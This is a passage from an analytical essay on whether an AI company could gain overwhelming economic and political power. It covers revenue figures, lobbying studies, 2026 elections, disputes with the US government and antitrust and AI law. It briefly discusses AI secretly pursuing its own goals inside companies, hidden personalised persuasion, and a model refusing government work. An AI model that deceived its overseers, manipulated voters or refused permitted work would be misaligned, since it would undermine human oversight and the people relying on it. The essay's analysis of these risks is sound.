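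Leaked figures can be accurate. In August, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cited a report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion in its latest quarter and had a run rate of $65 billion a year. Anthropic's filing later gave the quarterly figure as $11.56 billion. Anthropic left its run rate blank when it first filed, but four times its third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the gap between them is less exact than it looks.

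At their third-quarter pace, the two companies together would have revenue of about $108 billion a year, equal to 0.09% of world output. This figure overstates their share, because world output counts only the value each business adds, and AI companies pay much of their revenue to the companies that supply their chips and data centres.

Growth matters more than size in Davidson's argument, and Anthropic has grown very fast. Its revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If revenue kept growing at 47% a quarter, it would pass half of today's world output in about four and a half years. If the growth rate instead kept falling by two-thirds every quarter, as it did between those two quarters, revenue would level off at around $85 billion a year. Two quarters are too few to tell which projection is closer to the truth. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth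 "may not be sustainable", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), though such warnings are routine.

Share prices roughly indicate what investors believe. Half of the world's capital would be worth $200 trillion, so a 1% chance of owning it would be worth $2 trillion. Anthropic's total market value was briefly about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and most of its shareholders were presumably paying for ordinary future profits. Investors therefore seem to think the chance is well below 1%, or that they would never see the money. They could be wrong, but they have a lot of money at stake.

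### The argument over the last private company

In August 2026 a public dispute began over the idea that one firm might replace all the others. Gavin Baker, who manages the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast All-In that several people he trusted had told him about a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Baker's secondhand account, Amodei said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point".

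Sholto Douglas, a technical lead at Anthropic, called the claim "completely false", and the company's head of communications called it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker replied, "Thank you for setting the record straight," according to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*. The Spanish technology site Xataka describes this reply as a retraction. Baker still made the broader criticism that Amodei's warnings encourage regulation, which he thinks inevitably concentrates power in a few companies and politicians.

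Amodei then joined in, though David Sacks, the podcast's co-host and a former White House adviser on AI, later pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the remark. Amodei did say that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing, but that this was very different from saying only one or a few companies would exist. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that Amodei attributed this concentration to the way models improve with more resources, rather than to regulation. He thought open models would only shift power towards whoever owned the most chips.

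A second-hand claim that its source has withdrawn is not evidence of what Anthropic expects. Amodei's public statement is more useful, since a chief executive gains little by admitting that his industry concentrates power. But his statement is much weaker than Davidson's first step, because several companies can each own a great many chips.

### Can opponents unite in time?

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a blog post prompted by the quarrel, treats it as plausible that some people at Anthropic expect only one company to survive. Baker's retraction leaves little support for this claim, but the post's main argument doesn't depend on it.

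The post argues that a company reaches "escape velocity", the point after which it can't be stopped, if it gains power faster than the people it threatens can notice, agree to cooperate and act. Whether it gets there depends on how powerful it is, how fast its power grows, how willing its opponents are to unite, and how strong they would be together.

Suppose a firm starts with 1% of its potential opponents' combined resources, and they need two years to unite. If the firm doubles in size every six months, its resources will equal 16% of theirs by then, and they can still restrain it. If it doubles every three months, it will overtake them after about 20 months, before they unite.

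Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan each expanded quickly at first, then slowed, which gave their enemies time to form a coalition. Even the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against Germany. But these were states with armies, while a company starts out subject to a state's courts and police.

The post cites the growth of Anthropic's annualized revenue from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, a doubling about every two months, as an early sign of unusual speed. By the third quarter, revenue was doubling only about every five and a half months. The post also describes a price war started by Meta and an alliance of large AI companies in support of open models as among the first signs of a coalition against Anthropic. Such a coalition is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, since Meta would want to win customers anyway.

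Opponents may not need to match a company's size to stop it. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and it gets much of its computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If some of these companies felt threatened, they could hurt Anthropic badly. But they also profit from its growth, and Google and Amazon each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, so they might wait too long to act.

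One reader of the post suggested another advantage for the leader, which is that copies of the same AI may cooperate better than AIs from different developers. The largest supplier's systems would then work together more smoothly than its opponents' systems, so the firm could grow past the size at which human organisations become unwieldy.

### Copying, machines and governments

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that no single project is likely to outgrow the rest of the world. He expects progress in AI to come from many improvements by many teams, which trade with one another and copy what works. The leader and the other teams then all gain from one another's discoveries. This is roughly why the richest country hasn't left all the others behind, even though knowledge helps produce more knowledge.

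Hanson's argument fits what has happened among AI companies so far, but it becomes weaker if the leader stops selling its best work. Davidson considers copying the strongest objection to one country outgrowing the world, because a country's companies would compete to sell new technology abroad and buyers could take it apart to copy it. A single company could refuse any sale that would help others catch up, but it would give up a lot of revenue just when it needed money to build factories.

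In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader who had worked on the AI 2027 forecasts doubted that copying would be quick enough. If AI made research 100 times faster, people without similar AI might need months or years to understand a new robot, and it would be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that other countries would buy powerful AI from the leader's competitors or build their own a little later. They therefore disagree about whether the leader would have a monopoly on powerful AI.

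They also disagreed about ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on advanced chips. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-best AI company. The reader answered that a superintelligent AI could buy ASML, steal its data, hire away its staff or order from its suppliers. Davidson thought that theft would be difficult, because ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in people's heads, and that copying its factories would take many months even with excellent AI. That delay could be enough to lose a race of six to nine months.

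Davidson is more convincing here, at least about the first few months. Better AI can design a machine in seconds, but somebody still has to mine the metal, pour the concrete and test the machine. The reader's best answer was that AI might invent entirely new ways of making things, such as microscopic robots. He put the chance of this within three months at more than 5% but less than 50%, a range too wide to be very useful.

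Governments could also step in, though Forethought sets aside the possibility that they would use force. They would have strong reasons to act, since a company that owned half the world's factories could make many weapons. They could intervene without new technology, as the Trump administration did in June 2026 when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Factories are also easier to tax than software. If an American company built its robots in Germany, the German government could take a share of what they produced.

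Even a company that outgrew the world might not be able to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons prevent the United States from imposing its will there. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, though he thought a large enough lead in technology might eventually let the leader disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. A company would have to do this without its own army, while based in a country whose government has one.

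## How could economic power become political power?

Even without an army, a company could gain power over a government by paying for lobbyists and election campaigns, persuading voters, or becoming a supplier that the government can't do without. If AI eventually did most of the work, governments would also depend less on ordinary people and might have less reason to listen to them. But in 2026, many of the US candidates that technology billionaires paid to support lost. The US government also got Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models in a single evening, though a company with no serious rivals would be harder to resist.

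### Money that protects itself

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) warns of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence. A rich company uses its money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money. As the company grows, gaining political power becomes easier and more necessary. A big company can offer officials well-paid jobs after they leave government, and the offer is worth more if the company will clearly still exist by then. A company with large monopoly profits also has more to lose if politicians take them away.

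Zingales gives the example of Citigroup, which combined a bank with an insurance company in 1998, before the law allowed it. Rubin, then the Treasury Secretary, worked hard to win support for a law that would allow such combinations. He left office in July 1999, the day after the House passed its version, and that October Citigroup hired him on $15 million a year with no operating responsibility. This doesn't show that the job was a reward, because Rubin had helped run Goldman Sachs before he entered government and could probably have found a similar job anyway.

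Companies spend little on politics. In 2014 Google spent $16 million on lobbying, about 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales thinks this may be a sign of strength, because the public is too disorganised to put up much opposition and officials already want to stay on good terms with large employers. He would therefore judge a company's power by what it gets from government. He points out that the Federal Trade Commission dropped a case against Google even though its own staff had concluded that the company was breaking the law. The example is weaker now, because the government later sued Google over its search business and won in 2024, though by then Google had kept its dominant position for another decade.

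Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, built a mathematical model of this circle of economic and political power and found that it has a limit. In the model, a policymaker can keep competitors out of a market in return for a share of the protected firm's profits. Suppose the firm earns $100 million a year with protection. If its rivals are nearly as good, it would earn only $40 million without protection, so the policymaker can demand a large part of the $60 million difference. If the firm gets so far ahead that it would earn $95 million anyway, protection is worth only $5 million to it, and the policymaker loses most of her bargaining power.

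She therefore has a reason to let competitors in before that happens, so that they can catch up. ProMarket's *the understated relationship between market dominance and political influence* (2022) explains that the firm expects this and stops improving its products. Customers are left with a monopoly that hardly innovates, which is bad for them, but the firm does not keep pulling further ahead.

A superintelligent adviser could weaken a policymaker's threat to let in a firm's competitors. The threat works only if she notices the firm's lead in time and competitors can still catch up. If the lead grew from small to enormous within months, the firm might no longer need protection by the time she reacted.

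### Do mergers lead to more lobbying?

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tests whether firms with more market power put more effort into politics. Firms gain little from a favourable rule when competition forces them to pass much of the benefit on to customers. If they merge, they can keep more of it.

In the basic model, customers pay a price of A + R − Q. Q is the total quantity the firms sell, A reflects the size of the market, and R is how much government policy helps the firms, for example by taxing imports. Each unit costs 1 to make. If A is 11 and a new import tax raises R from 0 to 1, two competing firms gain about 2.33 each, or 4.67 together. If they had already merged, they would gain 5.25. The merged firm therefore has more reason to lobby for the tax than the two separate firms combined, and over twice as much as either one alone.

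Cowgill and colleagues then followed companies registered with the US financial regulator from 1999 to 2017. After an average merger, the companies involved spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying every six months, an increase of about 15% to 35%. Their campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and that result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. A merger also made companies 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, a sizeable change given that only 8% of the companies lobbied at all at the start. Once a company had a team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

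Companies might merge and lobby for the same reason, such as a change in their industry. To try to rule this out, Cowgill and colleagues compared companies before and after they merged, allowing for other trends, and also used waves of mergers across the economy that affected some kinds of companies more than others. Both methods gave similar answers. They also found little sign that companies had lobbied more beforehand to get their mergers approved. The effect was stronger for larger companies and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts. However, they cite work by McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), who found no strong link between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

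The study measured what companies spent, so it does not show whether the spending got them what they wanted. It also covered mergers, while the firm in the scenario might grow mostly by taking its rivals' customers. That firm would have much the same reason to lobby, because it too would face fewer competitors.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups with opposing goals spent about $117 million on the 2026 US elections to influence AI policy. The donor information in the table comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

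| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Important donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half of the $80 million raised |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
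| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's better record is misleading, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The best-known fight between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate, Alex Bores, who had designed New York's AI regulation law, lost. His defeat might frighten other politicians, but it also drove supporters of regulation to organise. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. A company that had replaced its staff with AI would not face such protests.

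A favoured candidate can also change sides. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

Elon Musk spent over $445 million, far more than both networks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million went to Republicans in Texas, yet Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Politicians who depend on those voters have good reason to ignore the industry's money.

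Money may work better in elections that fewer voters follow, such as primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest AI political networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Blocking a law also takes fewer votes than passing one. Most federal laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a company that profits from the absence of rules needs only 41 senators to block them.

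The two networks partly cancelled each other out. Zingales says one reason concentration makes companies politically stronger is that it removes this kind of disagreement within an industry. A single dominant AI company would have no rival like Anthropic or OpenAI funding the other side, and it could afford to spend much more. Anthropic's sales averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so about 15 hours of sales would have covered everything the two networks spent.

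### Could an AI persuade the voters itself?

A company might need fewer advertisements if its AI could win people over in conversation. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations are the more impressive result because people gave real money, rather than just telling a researcher that they had changed their minds.

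To win an election this way, a company would have to reach a lot of people. Suppose a candidate is losing 51% to 49%, and talking to an AI would make 3 in every 100 of the opponent's supporters switch to the losing candidate. About two-thirds of the opponent's supporters would have to talk to the AI just to produce a tie. A campaign could hardly persuade that many people to use its chatbot, but a company with a popular chatbot might already be talking to them. Anthropic described its Fable 5 model as serving hundreds of millions of people.

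Voters can also hear the other side from a different chatbot, if one exists. A small bias in one company's AI would probably achieve little unless that company had most of the users. Researchers can ask several chatbots the same political question and compare the answers, but they would struggle to find a bias that an AI showed only to certain people. Kastner's story of a chief executive who quietly takes over depends on that kind of hidden, personal influence. Whether such influence could give someone control of a country remains untested, since the experiments with debaters and canvassers measured only persuasion in separate conversations.

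### Can a government do without its supplier?

A dispute in 2026 showed how much pressure Anthropic and the US government could put on each other. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use whatever it bought for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that in February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a supply chain risk. Previous governments had used that label only for foreign adversaries.

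Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that he had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticising the government. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold his decision under the second law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

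The Washington judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they could reach this conclusion without finding bad intentions at Anthropic, because the model had once refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it.

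The Commerce Department took harsher action against Anthropic. On 12 June it barred the company from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. It believed that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The department lifted the order at the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and access began to return on 1 July.

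So the government could still overrule one of its most important AI suppliers, at least for a few weeks. But the Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies sold comparable models, and even so, it was still removing Claude from its systems seven months later. If only one company had AI good enough to plan a war, the Pentagon would have to accept that company's terms or use a worse model. The Commerce Department's order would also have done much less to a company that kept its best model for itself, because the company could have complied by letting only its American employees use it.

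Whether government control is good depends on the government's aims. A state that can overrule every AI company is well protected against rule by one of them, but its citizens may be less protected against the state. In this dispute, the supplier used its bargaining power to limit surveillance and automated killing, which a company could not do if the state could overrule it.

### What if governments no longer needed people?

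Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. This gives people some power even between elections, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. As AI takes over more roles, that reason weakens, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans a takeover.

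Automation and corporate political influence could also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favored automated businesses, and those laws would help them replace more workers. People might object, but they would have lost some of their power to influence the outcome.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare AI to oil, which has made some governments rich without making their people better off. A ruler who gets his money from oil wells can neglect schools and hospitals and still pay his army. They argue that if most income came from AI, the people who controlled the AI would have less reason to invest in anyone else.

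Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in tax from ordinary people's wages and spending, and $5 from one AI company. A general strike would worry ministers much more than the company's threat to move abroad. If AI took over most of the work, and the government came to get $80 from the company and $5 from ordinary people, the company could expect ministers to respond to it sooner than to strikers.

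The researcher Rose Hadshar thinks elections could continue after such a change but lose their effect. People would still vote, and parties would still take turns in office. But whichever party won, the new government might depend on the same few AI systems for its revenue, advice and police.

Pensioners give us good reason to doubt that people lose their power when they stop being useful. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, so oil wealth doesn't always lead governments to neglect their citizens. But Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, and pensioners' votes matter only because officials count them honestly and soldiers obey the winner.

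States begin with large advantages over companies. A company owns its data centres and robots only as long as courts recognise its property and police protect it. The government can tax the company, fine it, or cut off its electricity. A company could ignore the government only if the people or machines that enforce the law obeyed the company instead. A company that wanted to rule would therefore gain far more from controlling the AI in the army and police than from controlling the AI in offices and shops.

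If the government kept that control but no longer needed its citizens, they could still end up powerless, under a dictatorship rather than a company. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger as a warning that ordinary people could lose power than as a prediction that a firm will end up in control. It also depends on AI replacing not just office staff but also soldiers and manual workers, which may take much longer.

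### How states took power back

The English East India Company came closer to ruling as a state than any modern company has. Zingales recounts that it began in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly on trade, which it extended to 233 years. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the Company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The Company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a new monopoly and used lobbying and bribes to get further extensions.

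By 1764 the East India Company effectively ruled Bengal. Drought struck there in 1769, and a year later the company raised its already heavy land tax. Zingales writes that more than 10 million people starved, or one Bengali in three, though some historians give much lower estimates.

The East India Company began to lose its independence in 1773, when it needed a government loan and Parliament used the opportunity to start supervising it. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest, on tea, in 1833. The Crown took over its territory in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India. The British state took 85 years to go from supervision to full control, and for much of that time it profited from the Company's conquests.

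John D. Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, refined about 90% of America's oil by around 1880. It got secret discounts from the railways, and in 1881 the journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd suggested that it had great influence over Pennsylvania's legislature. Congress passed the first federal antitrust law in 1890. Two years later, a court in Ohio ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust that held the business together. The owners eventually reorganised in New Jersey, where the law let one company own others.

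The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906. In 1911, the Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up, 21 years after the antitrust law passed. By then, new oil fields and new competitors had reduced its share of refining to roughly two-thirds. The break-up ended Rockefeller's control of the industry but made him richer, because shares in the separate companies soared.

According to Zingales, the United States needed about four decades of reform, up to the 1930s and 1940s, to restore a reasonable balance between business and government. A firm that doubled in size every year would grow about a thousandfold in one decade. Governments can act much faster when they see a threat to national security, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. But a company that sold cheap goods might not look like a threat until the country depended on it, as in Critch's story.

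## What could law and governance do about it?

In the United States, a company that came to dominate because its AI gave it better advice might not break any competition law. The newer laws on AI developers deal mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and barely address an obedient adviser that makes its owner too powerful. Most proposals to share access, profits or ownership need either the company's consent or a government strong enough to impose them without it.

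### Winning fairly is legal

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust law, makes it an offence to monopolise a market. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a company commits this offence if it has monopoly power and gained or kept that power wilfully, not through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". The Court ruled against Grinnell, whose companies had 87% of the market for fire and burglar alarms monitored from a central station and had gained that share partly by buying competitors and agreeing with others to divide up territory.

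Suppose a supermarket's AI adviser finds cheaper suppliers and better sites until 80% of the country's shoppers go there. The supermarket has a monopoly, but it has probably done nothing illegal under *Grinnell*, because it grew through business acumen, even though it rented that acumen from an AI. It could then raise its prices, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that charging monopoly prices is not illegal in itself. Vincent and colleagues cite that case as an example of US courts relaxing the rules against monopoly to reward the developers of new technology.

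This makes sense for ordinary companies. If winning too many customers were illegal, a firm with 45% of its market would have a reason to stop improving. But the rule relies on rivals catching up eventually, and a superintelligent adviser that only one firm had might prevent that.

*Trinko* also confirmed that a company usually has no duty to deal with its competitors, so an AI supplier could probably keep its best model for itself and use it to open its own supermarkets. Selling the model to one supermarket on condition that no other supermarket could have it would be legally riskier, because American courts can strike down exclusive contracts that shut competitors out of much of a market.

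EU law goes a little further. Under Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, a company may be dominant but may not abuse its position, and charging unfair prices is one of the listed abuses. If the supermarket grew to 80% of the market, it could not, in principle, overcharge its customers. In practice, the European Commission rarely brings cases about high prices alone, because it has to show what a fair price would be. It often does this by comparing the company's prices with those of similar firms, and there might be no similar firms if the company has a unique adviser.

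The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers", whether or not they have committed an abuse. These are companies that typically have a market value of at least €75 billion and run a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not use its business customers' private data to compete with them, a rule that would suit the clients of an AI adviser very well. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide sales.

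However, the DMA covers only listed kinds of service, such as search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not a separate category, though a popular chatbot might count as a virtual assistant. An adviser that only executives used would never reach the threshold of 45 million users. The Commission can designate smaller companies after an investigation, but only for services on the list. A retailer that used an AI only to run its own shops would fall outside the DMA.

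Merger control applies earlier, when a firm spends its gains on acquisitions. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, by more than 100 points to above 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so a firm with 30% of a concentrated market would trigger the presumption by buying a rival with just 2% (2 × 30 × 2 = 120). But if the same firm bought an insurance company, the index would not change in either market. A firm that used its adviser to buy and improve badly run companies in 30 different industries could therefore grow very large without triggering the presumption.

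Competition authorities have begun to treat some deals as mergers even when no company is bought. Britain's authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, though it cleared the deal. But merger law does not apply to a firm that grows by winning customers.

### Breaking up a firm that has broken no rule

Legislators could close the gap with a "no-fault" rule, which would let the state act against lasting market power no matter how a firm acquired it. The economist Carl Kaysen and the lawyer Donald Turner proposed one in 1959. They would have presumed market power when one company had at least half of a market's sales for five years or more, or when four or fewer companies had 80%. Congress never passed such a rule.

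Britain's competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes without accusing anyone of an offence. In 2009 it ordered BAA, which owned London's three largest airports, to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its Scottish airports. BAA fought the order in court and did not complete the last sale until 2013.

A no-fault rule would apply to the supermarket with 80% of shoppers, but a firm that doubled in size every year would grow 32-fold during the rule's five-year wait. A rule that applied sooner would punish more companies whose lead would have faded anyway. It could also discourage the leader from improving as it approached the threshold, much as the threat of new competitors does in the model by Callander and colleagues.

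Kaysen and Turner's rule would also miss a firm with 15% of every market. South Korea has tried to deal with that kind of size by putting special restrictions on business groups whose assets exceed 0.5% of the country's GDP, including limits on companies in a group owning shares in one another. The rules make it harder for a family to control a huge group with little money of its own, but a few groups such as Samsung still dominate the Korean economy. Tying a limit to national output is therefore feasible but does not guarantee much.

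### What courts have ordered

Even when a company breaks the law, courts have been cautious about remedies. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 the judge refused to order the sale, but he banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's Gemini chatbot, and required the company to share some of its search data with competitors. He thought AI chatbots had become a serious threat to Google.

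The FTC lost its case against Meta two months later. It had sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

Both judges saw new competition as a reason for restraint, which is sensible if the competition is real. But in a case against an AI supplier, judges would be comparing the products on sale. They would have to look inside the company to find out whether it was keeping a far better model for itself.

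The Google case took nearly five years from the complaint to the remedy. The remedy also depended on competitors being able to use what they received. Search data can help another search engine improve its results, but a supermarket would gain much less from its rival's sales records if the rival's advantage was better judgment.

### What the FTC is investigating

The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over the risks their AI might pose to consumers, not over market power. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long.

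The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. An unnamed source told Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the aim is to gather information on possible breaches of consumer protection law. That law lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as misleading users about a product's safety, but not against a company just because its AI made it too successful.

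An earlier inquiry came closer to the scenario: in 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their investments and partnerships so it could study their effect on competition. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the new investigation does not focus on those partnerships. Because the 2024 inquiry was a study, its findings could inform later cases, but the FTC could not use it to order anyone to change a contract.

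The new investigation might still be useful. Several of the incidents involved unreleased models, so documents about those models could show officials how far a company's private systems are ahead of the ones it sells.

### Do the AI laws cover models that nobody else can use?

An AI supplier might keep its best model for itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, meaning that an AI system is available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to do AI research inside the company first, and think competition could lead companies to release less. They worry that this could result in an AI that secretly pursues its own goals and a build-up of power that nobody outside the company notices.

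Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and bills from the United States and the EU. In most of them, the word "deploy" could be read broadly enough to cover internal use, and some definitions explicitly included it. But a court might not accept the broad reading, and a company with a great deal at stake would argue for the narrower one.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, came later in 2025 and directly addresses companies' use of their own models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The duty to publish a report on each new model does not apply to one that stays inside the company, because the law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to someone else. But large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from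 their own use of their models, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use. They must report serious safety incidents and may not punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

This gives California some information about secret models, though the public cannot demand to see the summaries. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident involving such things as weapons, cyberattacks or an AI that escapes control. That would not include an AI helping its maker take over one industry after another by legal means. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also less than Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

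New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except where the developer needed it to build or evaluate models. That exception could have exempted much of the research that worries Stix and colleagues. Lawmakers have since rewritten the act to follow California's more closely. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. The important questions about that law, and any that other states adopt, are whether its duties begin before a model is released and whether its definition of harm covers more than accidents and attacks.

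Under the EU AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the European market. According to an explanatory passage in the act, they do not apply to a model used purely for a company's internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An American company could therefore keep a model for its own research without taking on these duties. The exemption would be harder to claim if the company used the model to run shops in Germany.

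President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is broader in one way, as its name matches an order Trump signed the same day telling the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

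The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord, which The Western Journal quotes at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, requires monitoring "during training and deployment", so it should cover a model before its release, and perhaps one that the company never releases.

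But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. It does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and the areas it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking. A board committee might catch an AI that disobeyed the company, but it is less likely to object to one that was making the company extremely rich.

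In October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force also announced that companies across the industry must report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. This requirement could reveal a hidden model only if it misbehaved.

Congress could write a stronger rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

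That change matters because the states have done most of the lawmaking so far. The administration has tried to override state laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, but none of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). To pass a law, they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports support in both parties for safety rules on the most advanced models but describes the timing as uncertain.

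### Sharing out power and profits

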